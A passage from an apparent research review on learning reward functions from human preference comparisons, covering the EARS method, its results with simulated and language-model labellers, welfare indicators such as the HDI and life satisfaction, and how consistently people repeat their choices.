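A robot that only asks about its own surroundings may never find a choice that reveals a particular preference. If no route to a customer crosses grass, comparing routes won't show whether the customer minds a robot on the lawn. Tung and colleagues' method therefore designs new situations as well as new behaviour. It draws several sets of weights from the current belief, keeps those that differ most, finds the best trajectory under each, and picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. An outer search changes the surroundings, such as the type of road or the objects on a table, and repeats the process until it finds a setting where the best pair is especially informative.

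In a study with 25 people, the method needed only six comparisons per task. The correlation between learned and true reward was typically 0.97 for the robot arm and 0.78 for the delivery robot, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for a method that drew both behaviour and surroundings at random. People also found the designed comparisons easier. In the delivery simulations, random trajectories in random surroundings had done about as well as the designed comparisons, but real participants found them harder to interpret.

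In this study, the researchers told participants what to prefer, for example to keep the arm away from electronics. Merker and colleagues also gave their participants the objectives. Researchers need to assign goals so that they have a true reward for comparison, but both studies therefore measured how well people convey a goal they were given, without requiring them to work out what they wanted. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics research on learning from preferences uses a known reward function instead of people to answer the questions, because human answers cost too much.

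Tung and colleagues still need a simulator to produce their trajectories. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2020) similarly relied on a learned model of the world to create hypothetical behaviour for people to rate. EARS needs neither a simulator nor such a model.

### How EARS works

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill's method has two stages. In the design stage, two language models, both Google's Gemini 3 Pro, discuss the task. One plays a stakeholder, someone with an interest in the result, and the other plays a facilitator, who asks the questions. The conversation follows a fixed plan in which the stakeholder lists objectives, the two models drop any that can't be calculated from the available measurements, and they turn each remaining objective into a short piece of code that computes a feature. The number of features isn't set in advance.

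The models also estimate a range for each feature. If a feature lies between 0 and 1 at each step and the task has 192 steps, its total lies between 0 and 192. If an event can happen only once, such as a fatal failure, its total is 0 or 1.

In the question stage, EARS generates pairs by drawing each total independently from these ranges. It sets all features to zero except the one or two in which the pair differs. If answers are error-free, it looks for a pair that different weights, all consistent with the earlier answers, would rank differently. If answers are noisy, it trains ten small neural networks on the answers so far and favors pairs on which their predictions vary most. At the end, it discards the networks and fits a single weighted sum using the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

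Comparisons of two features suit a weighted-sum reward because each answer bounds one exchange rate, and two exchange rates are enough to work out a third. But pairs that hold health at zero can't show whether a labeller cares more about income in a country where people are unhealthy. A weighted sum couldn't represent that preference anyway.

### What the researchers tested

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used three simulated tasks, each with two true reward functions. In the pandemic task, the system can tighten or loosen restrictions at each step. Both true rewards penalise critical cases, strict rules and frequent changes. One also penalises tightening the rules while infections are very low, which the researchers describe as a political cost. Both give the same penalty for having 1% of the population in a critical condition as for the strictest lockdown.

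In the diabetes task, the system doses insulin over 5,760 steps. One true reward is based mainly on the patient's health risks, and the other mostly measures financial cost, including the cost of insulin and emergency care. In the traffic task, the system controls some of the cars on a highway. One true reward combines speed with safe distances and smooth driving, and the other is only the average speed.

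The researchers measured success by how well the learned reward's ranking of 500 simulated trajectories matched the true one. Their score is the trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues had introduced. Without ties, it is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The lowest possible score is −1, for the reverse order. A score of 0.84 means the two rewards agree on 92% of pairs, and 0.2 means they agree on 60%. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged, as it should. The measure also seems fairly stable. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) computed it using between 25 and 100 human preferences about a racing game, and the average hardly changed.

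But a good score doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The coefficient counts every pair equally, while a system that maximises a reward looks for the trajectory with the highest reward. A reward function could rank nearly all ordinary trajectories correctly and still be wrong about an extreme one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't train any system on the learned rewards, because training in these simulators takes too much computing power.

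### Results with a simulated labeller

In one set of tests, the answers to the comparisons came from a rule based on the true reward. With 2,000 noisy answers, EARS scored 0.73 on the pandemic reward with the political penalty and 0.94 on the one without. It scored 0.74 and 0.71 on the diabetes rewards, and 0.90 on the traffic reward for speed alone.

These scores may be somewhat too high. The true reward can be computed only from a real sequence of events, not from made-up totals, so the researchers fitted a substitute rule that works on totals. They fitted it to the same 500 trajectories they later used for scoring. The test shows that the question stage can recover weights from a labeller whose judgments fit the features, but it is weaker evidence that the features would work on new trajectories.

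The designed features were essential. When the researchers skipped the conversation and used the simulator's raw measurements as features, the scores fell to −0.42 and −0.05 on the pandemic rewards and to 0.44 and 0.07 on the diabetes rewards. Actively choosing the questions made the results worse here. This method favors questions to which the plausible weights imply different answers. Those weights differ greatly on measurements unrelated to the goal, so the algorithm kept choosing questions about those measurements.

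Using made-up trajectories instead of real ones did not put EARS at a disadvantage. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained neural networks on comparisons of real trajectories, giving some networks full step-by-step records and others totals. EARS needed far fewer answers than the networks with full records and usually did at least as well as those with totals. The networks had an advantage because their trajectories came from a system trained on the true reward.

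### Results with a language model as labeller

In the other set of tests, Gemini 3 Pro read a description of the goal and answered each comparison three times, and the majority answer counted. The baseline was a language model that wrote the reward function directly from the same description. This baseline was weaker than it would be in practice, where engineers usually watch the resulting behaviour and revise the code. The table gives the results for the most exact descriptions, which include the trade-offs. Another language model wrote these descriptions after seeing the true reward.

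| True reward function | Model writes the code | EARS, with the model answering comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with political penalty | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without political penalty | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Diabetes, health first | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Diabetes, cost first | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed, distance and smoothness | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS did better in five of the six tests, but the gap was clearly larger than the variation between the three runs in only two: the pandemic reward with the political penalty and the diabetes reward with health first. EARS also has to ask the language model a great many questions, while the rival method only has to ask it for the code.

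The researchers repeated the tests with plainer descriptions, closer to what a careful person might write. EARS scored between 0.74 and 0.95 on four of the six rewards, beating directly written code by margins that ranged from slight to large. Neither method came close to the right order for the pandemic reward with the political penalty. On the traffic reward with three aims, EARS scored about zero and the directly written code scored 0.27.

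The failures may have more than one source. On the pandemic reward with the political penalty, EARS scored 0.73 with answers from the simulated rule but only 0.32 with answers from the language model, even with the exact description. The features were apparently good enough, so much of the drop probably comes from the model's answers. On the diabetes rewards, however, scores were higher with the language model's answers than with the rule's, perhaps because the researchers had added noise to the rule's answers.

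In the plain description of the traffic task, safety comes first, and speed, distance and comfort should be balanced. The true reward gives distance only a tenth of the weight of speed. A labeller who followed the description would often disagree with the true reward, and many people would side with the labeller. This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because EARS still scored only 0.20 with the exact description, which includes the one-tenth weight.

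### The missing human labellers

No person answered any of these comparisons, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a study with experts in the relevant field. No later study of this kind has turned up. The closest is by Merker and colleagues, whose participants watched a robot arm move instead of reading summaries.

People would also differ from the simulated labellers in ways that affect the number of questions needed. The researchers set the noise so that the rule's answers were about 90% predictable on average across the 500 trajectories. The choice between plans A and B is much closer, at 57%, and active learning tends to select close comparisons because easy ones provide little information. At half a minute per comparison, a person would take almost 17 hours to give 2,000 answers. A study with people would have to spread the questions over many labellers, who may not share the same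 weights, or use far fewer answers from each.

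## Which indicators can stand for a long-term outcome, and what does each leave out?

The three rows that describe plans A and B cover very little of what would happen to a country in thirty years. Some omission is unavoidable. In *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012), the legal scholar Matthew Adler treats an outcome in policy analysis as a simplified model of a possible world. A possible world is a complete history, down to every meal and conversation, and nobody could rank two histories that detailed. Analysts therefore keep only the few characteristics they think matter for the decision. A model that suits one decision may be useless for another. For example, cost and expected deaths might be enough to compare two flood barriers, but comparing two constitutions would require more characteristics.

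### What a feature has to do

A summary feature should describe something people care about, in terms they understand. It also has to be measurable and predictable, because a system can't choose a plan based on a number nobody can forecast. Together, the features should cover everything that matters without counting anything twice.

Few indicators do all of this. Income per person has long data records, and economists forecast it routinely (though not well over thirty years), but people want it largely as a means to other things. A sense that life has meaning matters for its own sake, and researchers can ask about it in surveys, but it's hard to see how anyone would forecast a pension reform's effect on it after thirty years. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is easy to compute, but few labellers would know how a fall from 0.38 to 0.35 would affect people.

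The demands on the whole list also conflict, because covering more of what people want makes plans harder to compare. Suppose the designers of the table for plans A and B add the income of the poorest tenth, years lived in good health, daily happiness, air pollution, political freedom and public debt. Labellers would then need eight exchange rates instead of two, and many would probably look at three or four of the nine rows and skip the others. Some benefits could also count twice, because years in good health are part of life expectancy and daily happiness contributes to life satisfaction. The designers could make the comparison easy again by merging the nine rows into two or three composites, but then they would set most of the exchange rates themselves.

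### What people say they care about

In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012; journal version 2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tried to find out how much different aspects of wellbeing matter to people. They compiled a list of 136 aspects from major works of philosophy, psychology and economics. Of these, 113 are aspects of a person's own life, such as health, and 23 are aspects of a whole society, such as equality of opportunity.

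In December 2011, 5,397 American adults completed the online survey. The researchers dropped everyone who finished in under eight minutes, leaving 4,608 people, who were more educated and more often white than the population. Each person made 30 choices between two options with different consequences over the next four years. Some choices were personal decisions and others were votes on a national policy. For each choice, a table listed two, three, four or six aspects and marked which option was slightly, somewhat or much higher on each. Respondents were to assume the options were otherwise equal.

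Benjamin and colleagues pooled the answers and fitted a weighted sum to them. A weight of 0.42 on health means that moving health from "much higher" under one option to "much higher" under the other shifted the average answer by 42% of the answer scale. The table shows some of the weights. In votes, the wording changed from "your health" to "people's health", and so on.

| Aspect | Personal choices | Votes on policy |
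|---|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing of you and your family | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Health | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Being a good, moral person | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Having options and the freedom to choose | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| How much of the time you feel happy | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Chance to live a long life | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Material standard of living | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power | not asked | 0.39 |
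| Low unemployment | not asked | 0.24 |
| Average income (GDP per person) | not asked | 0.17 |
| Equality of income | not asked | 0.16 |

The family's overall wellbeing weighed most in personal choices, followed by the family's happiness and health. Of the 108 aspects that appeared in both personal choices and votes, life satisfaction ranked 11th in personal choices and the share of time spent happy ranked 31st. In votes, they ranked 53rd and 41st. These middle ranks mean little because the standard error on life satisfaction in votes was about 0.03, enough to move it about twenty places.

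No aspect had more weight in respondents' votes than freedom from corruption and abuse of power, which the summaries of plans A and B don't mention. Average income, the most prominent row in those summaries, had less than half as much weight. But respondents had to assume that a richer country was no healthier or more secure, so income's weight covers only what it adds beyond the other aspects. That weight would suit a summary with separate rows for health and security, but would be too low for one where income has to stand in for them.

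The weights can't go directly into a reward function, because nobody knows how many dollars count as "much higher" average income, or how many years count as a "much higher" chance of a long life. Benjamin and colleagues used the same labels for every aspect to keep the survey simple, but ideally they would show each change in its own units, as the table for plans A and B does. They also cite a study closer to that table, Adler and Dolan (2008), in which 72 students ranked whole lives described by income, health, happiness and life expectancy.

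The survey gives some evidence on how many rows people can handle. The range of the weights roughly halved between tables with two aspects and tables with six, so each aspect influenced the answer less, though some of this may only reflect the fixed ends of the answer scale. The relative sizes of the weights changed less. Weights from tables of different lengths had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 in personal choices and 0.52 to 0.70 in votes, where the correlations were lower partly because there was less data. If the relative weights are similarly stable in tables with real units, the two-feature limit in EARS may be stricter than necessary.

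Benjamin and colleagues also propose a test for double counting. Researchers would measure how much people value a small rise in life satisfaction, in units of health, and do the same for a small rise in the feeling that their activities are worthwhile. Then they would offer both rises together. If the separate values are 3 and 2 but the pair is worth only 4, the two aspects overlap. The rises have to be small because people might otherwise value the pair less just because they already have enough of both.

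Indicators in a short list need different weights than they would in a complete one, because each also represents omitted aspects of the outcome that tend to change with it. If unemployment is the only indicator related to security, its weight should include some of the weight that security would have had. This works only while unemployment and security keep changing together, and a new policy could change one without the other.

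### Preferences and welfare

Many philosophers object that giving people what they prefer is not the same as making their lives better. A person may want something because she is misinformed, or ask for little because she has grown used to having little. She may also want things that never affect her. Someone can want a distant forest to survive without being any better off when it does, and respondents gave a weight of 0.22 to the condition of animals, nature and the environment in the world. The economist Amartya Sen also objects that moral judgments may need information beyond how well off each person is.

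Benjamin and colleagues concede that it is "surely wrong" to assume that stated preferences are unbiased, but they argue that the alternative, letting experts choose the aspects and weights, is paternalistic. They add that abstract choices may even be a better guide than real ones, because people may answer with the preferences they would like to have and leave out those they are ashamed of, such as racist ones. They also include freedoms and rights among the aspects to try to address part of Sen's objection.

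Something like this clean-up may have happened in the survey, where social status and power over other people had negative weights, although much other research suggests that people do care about status. The clean-up also has a drawback, because if people do mind falling behind their neighbours, a plan based on these answers could leave them less content than they expected.

Some preferences have nothing to do with a person's own welfare. This matters less for learning a reward, because the aim is to find out which results people want, and they may want the forest to survive. Misinformed preferences are still a problem, and a short summary can't do much to correct them.

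### Income and output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, mostly at market prices. Gross national income (GNI) counts what its residents earn, including earnings from abroad. To compare incomes, statisticians adjust for price levels and divide by population.

Prices can supply the weights for this sum, so it needs no survey. A shopper who buys both bread and cinema tickets adjusts her purchases until the last dollar spent on each is worth the same to her. If a ticket costs four times as much as a loaf, one more ticket is worth about four more loaves to her. The price ratio is therefore an exchange rate based on real choices.

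This doesn't help with things that have no price, such as political freedom or time with one's family. GDP also largely misses unpaid work. If two parents pay each other to look after their children, GDP rises even though the children get the same care. According to the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), official data for the poorest economies miss considerable subsistence and other non-market production.

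An extra thousand dollars also does less for a rich person than for a poor one, which is why UNDP uses the logarithm of income. Using logarithms would also improve the reward for plans A and B, which currently counts every percentage point of growth equally. Growth from 0% to 30% would then add ln(1.3) ≈ 0.26 to the measure, and growth from 30% to 60% would add only ln(1.6/1.3) ≈ 0.21. The reward would still be a weighted sum, so the fitting method wouldn't change.

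### Life satisfaction and happiness

Since 2011, Britain's statistics office has asked a large sample of people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays and how happy they felt yesterday. The indicator is the average answer. Life satisfaction can reflect unemployment, loneliness or a noisy street without anyone choosing weights for them, because respondents weigh these things themselves. The question about yesterday is closer to a measure of mood, and can miss things that make a life worthwhile but not very pleasant.

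Both answers use a scale with fixed ends, although many things that make a life better have no upper limit. Respondents must therefore decide what the top of the scale means, which *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data for Welfare Analysis* calls the calibration problem. One person may compare her life with every human life, including LeBron James's, and another only with lives that seem realistic for him. A whole country's standard may also change over thirty years. If average satisfaction is 7.0 both before and after incomes double, we can't tell from the average whether the money did nothing for people or a 7 now describes a better life.

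People also differ in how they use the numbers. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some respondents simplify the scale by using only a few of its numbers. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measured differences in scale use in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* by asking 18 questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a grey circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Half the questions were about pictures and half were about short descriptions of a situation in someone's life. Their main sample was 3,358 American workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk.

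They found that two numbers describe a person's use of the scale fairly well:

answer = shifter + stretcher × (average respondent's answer) + error

Suppose the average respondent would rate two lives at 40 and 80. Someone with a shifter of 20 and a stretcher of 0.75 would rate them at 50 and 80. If her life improved from the first to the second, her rating would rise by 30 points instead of 40.

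About three fifths of the differences in scale use came from habits that people carried from one subject to another. The rest was specific to the subject, so questions about circles can correct only part of the problem. As a check, the researchers had people rate their own height from 0 to 100 and also give it in feet and inches. The coefficient relating the two answers should be 1 if they differed only because of scale use and random error. It was 0.49 before adjustment and 0.85 after.

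The adjustment hardly changed the links between life satisfaction and factors such as income, marriage and unemployment, but it changed several of the links with anxiety. Different groups used the scale in similar ways near 70, the average score for life satisfaction, but differed more around 55, the average for freedom from anxiety. On four standard wellbeing questions, adjustment also cut the variance (the spread of people's answers) by more than half. About four fifths of that reduction came from removing random error in the answers, and one fifth from correcting for differences in scale use. Unadjusted surveys therefore seem to overstate inequality in wellbeing.

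These results are fairly reassuring for a national average, at least for life satisfaction. But Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues studied people at one time, or seven weeks apart, and their sample didn't represent the population. They point out that scale use may change over time, which would be a more serious problem for a thirty-year plan. The labeller who reads "+0.4 points" faces another difficulty, because she has to imagine the change on a scale she may use differently from the people who answered.

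Exchange rates between outcomes are especially unreliable when they are inferred from life satisfaction. Economists often estimate how much income would make up for unemployment by comparing the effects of the two on life satisfaction. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) repeated over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers on wellbeing, allowing the steps on the scale to be unequal. The direction of an effect rarely changed, but relative sizes were unreliable even when the steps were only modestly unequal. This is a good reason to ask people for exchange rates directly. It also means that a point of life satisfaction is a poorly defined unit, regardless of whether it matters more to people who are dissatisfied.

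### Length and quality of life

In *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*, Fleurbaey and Ponthiere (2022) follow Sen in holding that a measure of a society's achievements can hardly ignore how long its members live. The usual indicator is life expectancy at birth, which is how long a newborn would live on average if one year's death rates at every age never changed.

Labellers could easily misread this indicator as a record of how long people lived. In the table for plans A and B, "+2 years" would describe death rates in year thirty. A famine in year ten could kill a million people without changing that figure. A row for deaths over the whole period would include those deaths, and it would also be a sum over steps, which suits EARS.

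Life expectancy also counts a year in constant pain the same as a year in good health. In personal choices, Benjamin and Heffetz's respondents gave health a weight of 0.42 and the chance to live a long life only 0.26. Health economists often use quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as a fraction of a healthy one. For example, seventy healthy years plus ten years weighted at 0.6 make 76 quality-adjusted life years. But someone has to choose the 0.6, and the labeller sees only the total.

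Poverty, like poor health, can make a year of life worse. In *The Poverty-Adjusted Life Expectancy index*, Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2021) adjust life expectancy for poverty instead of health. They criticise most mainstream measures of human development for combining poverty and mortality in an ad hoc way.

### Inequality

An average can rise while most people get nothing. To correct for this, UNDP uses a measure of inequality named after the economist Anthony Atkinson:

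A = 1 − (geometric mean / ordinary mean)

If two people earn 10,000 and 40,000 dollars, the ordinary mean is 25,000. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is 20,000, so A is 0.2. By this measure, the pair is as well off as two people who earn 20,000 each. Other versions of Atkinson's measure penalise inequality more or less heavily, so choosing a version means deciding how much average income is worth giving up for equality.

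UNDP calculates A separately for life expectancy, schooling and income. For Nepal in 2023, the values were 0.15, 0.40 and 0.32. As UNDP acknowledges, separate calculations don't show whether the same people are disadvantaged in several ways. If the poor die young in one country and the rich die young in another, but the spread of incomes and of lifespans is the same in both, the measured inequality is also the same, though most of us would think the first country more unjust.

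Income inequality may also not be what people mean when they call a society unfair. In the policy votes, respondents gave a weight of 0.16 to equality of income, but 0.24 to equality of opportunity and 0.30 to society helping the poor and others who struggle, both of which are harder to measure than incomes.

### The exchange rate inside a composite

The Human Development Index (HDI), which UNDP has published since 1990, combines life expectancy, schooling and income in one number. As UNDP describes the current version, each part first becomes an index, normally between 0 and 1:

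health = (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20)

education = average of (expected years of schooling / 18) and (mean years of schooling / 15)

income = ln(GNI per person / 100) / ln(75,000 / 100)

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

For Benin in 2023, the three indices were 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550, and the HDI was 0.515.

The formula contains an exchange rate between income and longevity. To find it, we can ask how much extra income would keep the HDI constant if life expectancy fell slightly. Education and the fixed divisors cancel out, so only the product (L − 20) × ln(Y/100) has to stay the same, where L is life expectancy and Y is income. For small changes this gives

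value of one year of life expectancy = Y × ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)

Benin had an income of $3,806 per person and a life expectancy of 60.8 years, so one year of life expectancy was worth 3,806 × 3.64 / 40.8, or about $340 of annual income per person. The same calculation with figures from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) gives about $3,340 for Bulgaria, nearly ten times as much. Brunei's income per person was above the index's $75,000 cap, so no rise in income could make up for even a small fall in life expectancy.

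*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculates how much a year of life expectancy was worth in the index after UNDP revised it in 2010. A year was worth $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The value was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, while income was 460 times higher. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents per person and shortened life expectancy by a year would have raised the country's score.

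Until 2010, UNDP took the ordinary average of the three indices. It switched to the geometric mean so that a country couldn't fully make up for bad health with high income. Ravallion found that the switch lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. The geometric mean multiplies the three indices together. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the formula's minimum that its income index was almost zero, so a few extra cents raised the product by a large percentage. The effect is weaker for countries well above the minimum, but it persists under the current formula. A country with an income of $500 and a life expectancy of 60 would raise its score as much by gaining $20 of income as by gaining a year of life expectancy.

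Ravallion also found the opposite problem with education. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), he calculates that the index values extra schooling at many times its economic return. This is a weaker criticism of the index, since people may want education for more than the wages it brings.

*Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (Ravallion, 2010) reports that Francisco Rodriguez, defending the index on UNDP's behalf, held that trade-offs between longevity and income were irrelevant to it and that it was even "incorrect" to calculate them. That position might be acceptable for a ranking that nobody uses to make decisions, but the trade-offs matter in a reward function, because a system that maximises it will trade longevity for income at whatever rate the formula implies.

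Ravallion proposed a different formula. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, agrees that this formula makes more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. He looks for the assumptions that cause each problem and shows how to build an index without them. Designers of a reward function would need to check both its trade-offs and its rankings, because a formula that ranks today's countries plausibly may still imply trade-offs that nobody would accept.

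The HDI can also score plans A and B, assuming the country starts with an income of $20,000 per person and a life expectancy of 75, and that schooling is the same under both. The product (L − 20) × ln(Y/100) is then 57 × ln(320) ≈ 329 for plan A and 58 × ln(260) ≈ 323 for plan B, so plan A ranks higher. Around these values, a year of life expectancy is worth about $2,900 of income per person, or 14 percentage points of income growth. The labeller whose weights favoured plan B valued a year at 15 points, which is almost the same. Her ranking differs from the HDI's because the HDI has no term for life satisfaction.

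## Do people give the same answer when asked twice?

The labeller's value for a year of life expectancy differs from the HDI's by one point, which means little unless she would give much the same answers next month. Test-retest consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) measured it for people's choices between whole lives, which resemble summaries of long-term outcomes more than most survey questions do. The study also gave the choices to a language model.

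### Choosing between two finished lives

The survey used 28 biographies of invented people, half of them women. Each biography is three to five paragraphs long and mentions the person's job, household income, family, age at death and cause of death. In one example, Mia tours parts of the South and the rural East in a band with her brothers, spends much of her money on cowboy boots, never marries, and dies of meningitis.

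A computer varied some details at random. Age at death ranged from 60 to 90, year of death from 2000 to 2019, and income from two thirds to four thirds of a typical level for the person's job. In a quarter of the pairs, one story had an added sentence about hardship at work, such as Mia's arguments with her siblings over the band's direction. Separately, in a quarter of the pairs, one story had an added remark about good health.

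Americans recruited online read six pairs and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" for each. The typical respondent spent 2.2 minutes on each pair. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a pair or failed checks for AI use. About four weeks later, they invited the remaining people to judge six more pairs, one of which was an exact repeat. The final data contain 29,748 choices from 2,907 people, weighted to match the adult population by age, gender, race, education and income.

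Income, age at death and hardship at work had statistically significant effects on people's choices, but good health and year of birth did not. People may still care about health, which had one of the largest weights in Benjamin and Heffetz's survey. In Mia's story, the only sign of good health is a remark that she took care of herself and was seldom ill, which a reader could easily miss. A table with a row for health would make it harder to overlook.

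The published results don't include the exchange rate between income and years of life, because the researchers report each human effect as 1 and measure the language model's effects against it. A companion paper, listed as an unpublished manuscript, covers that exchange rate. Chandra (2025), in *Living Large or Long*, registered its design in advance. Economists usually infer the value of a longer life from the extra pay people accept for slightly more dangerous jobs, whereas with the life stories nobody has to judge such small risks.

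### How much of an answer is random

When people saw the same pair again, they chose the same story 74% of the time. Since each story was about equally likely to be chosen, the test-retest correlation is the share of matching answers minus the share of changed ones, which is 0.49.

Abdel Haq and colleagues turn this into an estimate of noise. Write +1 for choosing one story and −1 for choosing the other, and let T be the answer that matches a person's true preference. Suppose she answers at random with probability q and otherwise answers T. Random answers average zero, so her average answer is (1 − q)T. If the randomness on the two occasions is independent, the average product of her two answers is

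(1 − q)T × (1 − q)T = (1 − q)²

because T² is always 1. This average product is the test-retest correlation, so

(1 − q)² = 0.49, and q ≈ 0.30

People therefore behaved as if they tossed a coin for 30% of their answers. Half of those tosses would land on the life they really preferred, so they chose that life about 85% of the time.

The same people also rated statements such as "Living a long life is very important to me" from 0 to 10. Those ratings had test-retest correlations between 0.62 and 0.84, compared with 0.49 for choices between stories. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a choice records only which story a person prefers, not how strongly. If we took ratings with a bell-shaped distribution and a correlation of 0.69, and kept only whether each was above or below the middle, the correlation would fall to 0.49. Since 0.69 is within the range for the attitude ratings,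 choices between lives are about as stable as the attitudes by this standard.

The estimate of q also counts real changes of mind over the four weeks as noise. But someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it just to be consistent, which would make the estimate too low.

### Separating noise from disagreement

When asked about the same pair twice, a person chose the same story 74% of the time. Two different people chose the same story 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. If everyone had the same preferences, these two rates would be equal, so the gap is evidence that people really disagree.

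Noise lowers both correlations by the same factor, (1 − q)², so dividing one by the other removes it:

0.217 / 0.489 ≈ 0.44

Two people who never answered at random would therefore agree on about 72% of pairs. Random answers account for 11 of the 39 percentage points of disagreement in the survey, and different preferences for the other 28.

To estimate the size of the minority on a typical pair, researchers also need to assume how disagreement varies between pairs. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume a standard bell- or U-shaped curve and estimate an average minority of 20%, give or take about 7 points. So on average, 80% of people really prefer one of the two lives, though noise makes the split look like 71% to 29%. The same two correlations would instead fit a minority of 17% if every pair were equally divisive, or 28% if people were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

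Collecting more answers can reduce the effect of noise on the learned reward, but it can't remove a real disagreement between the 80% of people who prefer one option and the 20% who prefer the other.

### Consistency in other surveys

Health economists often use discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between options described by a few attributes. The format of these experiments is closer to the table for plans A and B than the life stories are. Two such experiments, *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications* in Australia and *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, each repeated a question. Two other studies, *Ambiguity preferences for health* and *Experience and rationality under risk*, repeated risky choices between options that each person had found almost equally good.

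In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, people chose twice between being dead and living in the worst health a questionnaire could describe. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers a second time.

| What people chose between | When the question returned | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Death and the worst health state | In a later retest | 83% |
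| Ways of taking medication | In the same survey | 77% |
| Health gambles, nearly equal | In the same experiment | 76% |
| Two life stories | After about four weeks | 74% |
| Risky options, nearly equal | In the same experiment | 71% |
| Two chatbot answers | After three days | 68% |
| Packages of depression care | In the same survey | 58% |

Most of these figures lie between about two thirds and four fifths, but the differences between them are hard to interpret. People are more likely to remember their first answer when the question returns in the same survey. The chatbot study also let people rate two responses as about the same, so moving from a slight preference to a tie counted as a change. The Kenyan survey let participants refuse both packages, but few did. Its packages had eight attributes, which may be too many to weigh reliably, although the study did not isolate that effect.

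How often people repeat an answer also depends on how close the options are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labeller with the original weights chooses plan B 57% of the time. If her two answers are independent, they match only 51% of the time (0.57² + 0.43²), even though her values haven't changed. If plan B led by 3 instead of 0.3, they would match 91% of the time. A low retest rate can therefore mean careless labellers or close questions, and active learning is designed to select close questions.

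The chatbot study fits this pattern. People repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones, though with only 75 repeated comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on strong preferences. This makes the test less noisy, but someone who learned exchange rates only from strong preferences would lose the close comparisons, which give the most precise estimates of those rates.

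Changed answers also have little effect on the results when the two options are nearly equally good. *Ambiguity preferences for health* used a series of choices to narrow down the value at which a person found two options equally good. People reversed about a quarter of the repeated choices, but the final values from the original and repeated series had a correlation of at least 0.92.

People are much less consistent when they have to give a number than when they choose between two options. In the study with the worst health state, 83% of people made the same choice between that state and death both times. But the numbers they gave to place the state on a scale relative to death barely agreed from one time to the next, with an agreement coefficient of 0.12 out of 1. The group's average was more stable, at −0.09 the first time and −0.14 the second.

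Other methods of valuing health show mixed results. In a standard gamble, people say what risk of death they would accept for a cure, and in a time trade-off, they say how many years of life they would give up for one. *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D* found an agreement coefficient of 0.67 when standard gambles were repeated after three to four weeks, but six of the 21 people reversed the order of two severe health states. *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents* found only weak agreement between adolescents' repeated answers for all three methods tested (ratings, standard gambles and time trade-offs). The evidence favours asking labellers which outcome they prefer, rather than how much better it is.

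### Questions with an obvious answer

Many discrete choice experiments include a question in which one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute and better on some. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 112 experiments published in 2015, of which 28 had such a question. In the 14 studies with data, 0% to 21% of people chose the worse option. The rate exceeded 10% in only one study, and in that study neither option was at least as good on every attribute.

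Two other studies found similar rates. *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda* found that 3% to 8% of trainees chose the worse option, depending on their profession. *Patient preferences for maintenance therapy in Crohn's disease* included two tests, and no patient chose the worse option in either.

These rates are hard to explain if people answer a fixed share of questions at random. If they answered 30% of all questions that way, they would choose the worse option 15% of the time. The comparison is loose, because a life story takes more effort to read than a short table, but it suggests that much of the noise comes from close decisions, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. People may be even better at easy questions than that model implies. In seven of the 14 studies, fewer people chose the worse option than a model of the same type predicted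 from their other answers, while more people chose it in only two.

Researchers can also check whether someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data* collected the results of consistency checks from 55 data sets. Repeated questions had the highest failure rate, while the A-to-C check had no failures in the three data sets that included it. Three data sets are very few, but the result is encouraging because a reward function gives each outcome a single number, so it can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

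### What random answers do to the weights

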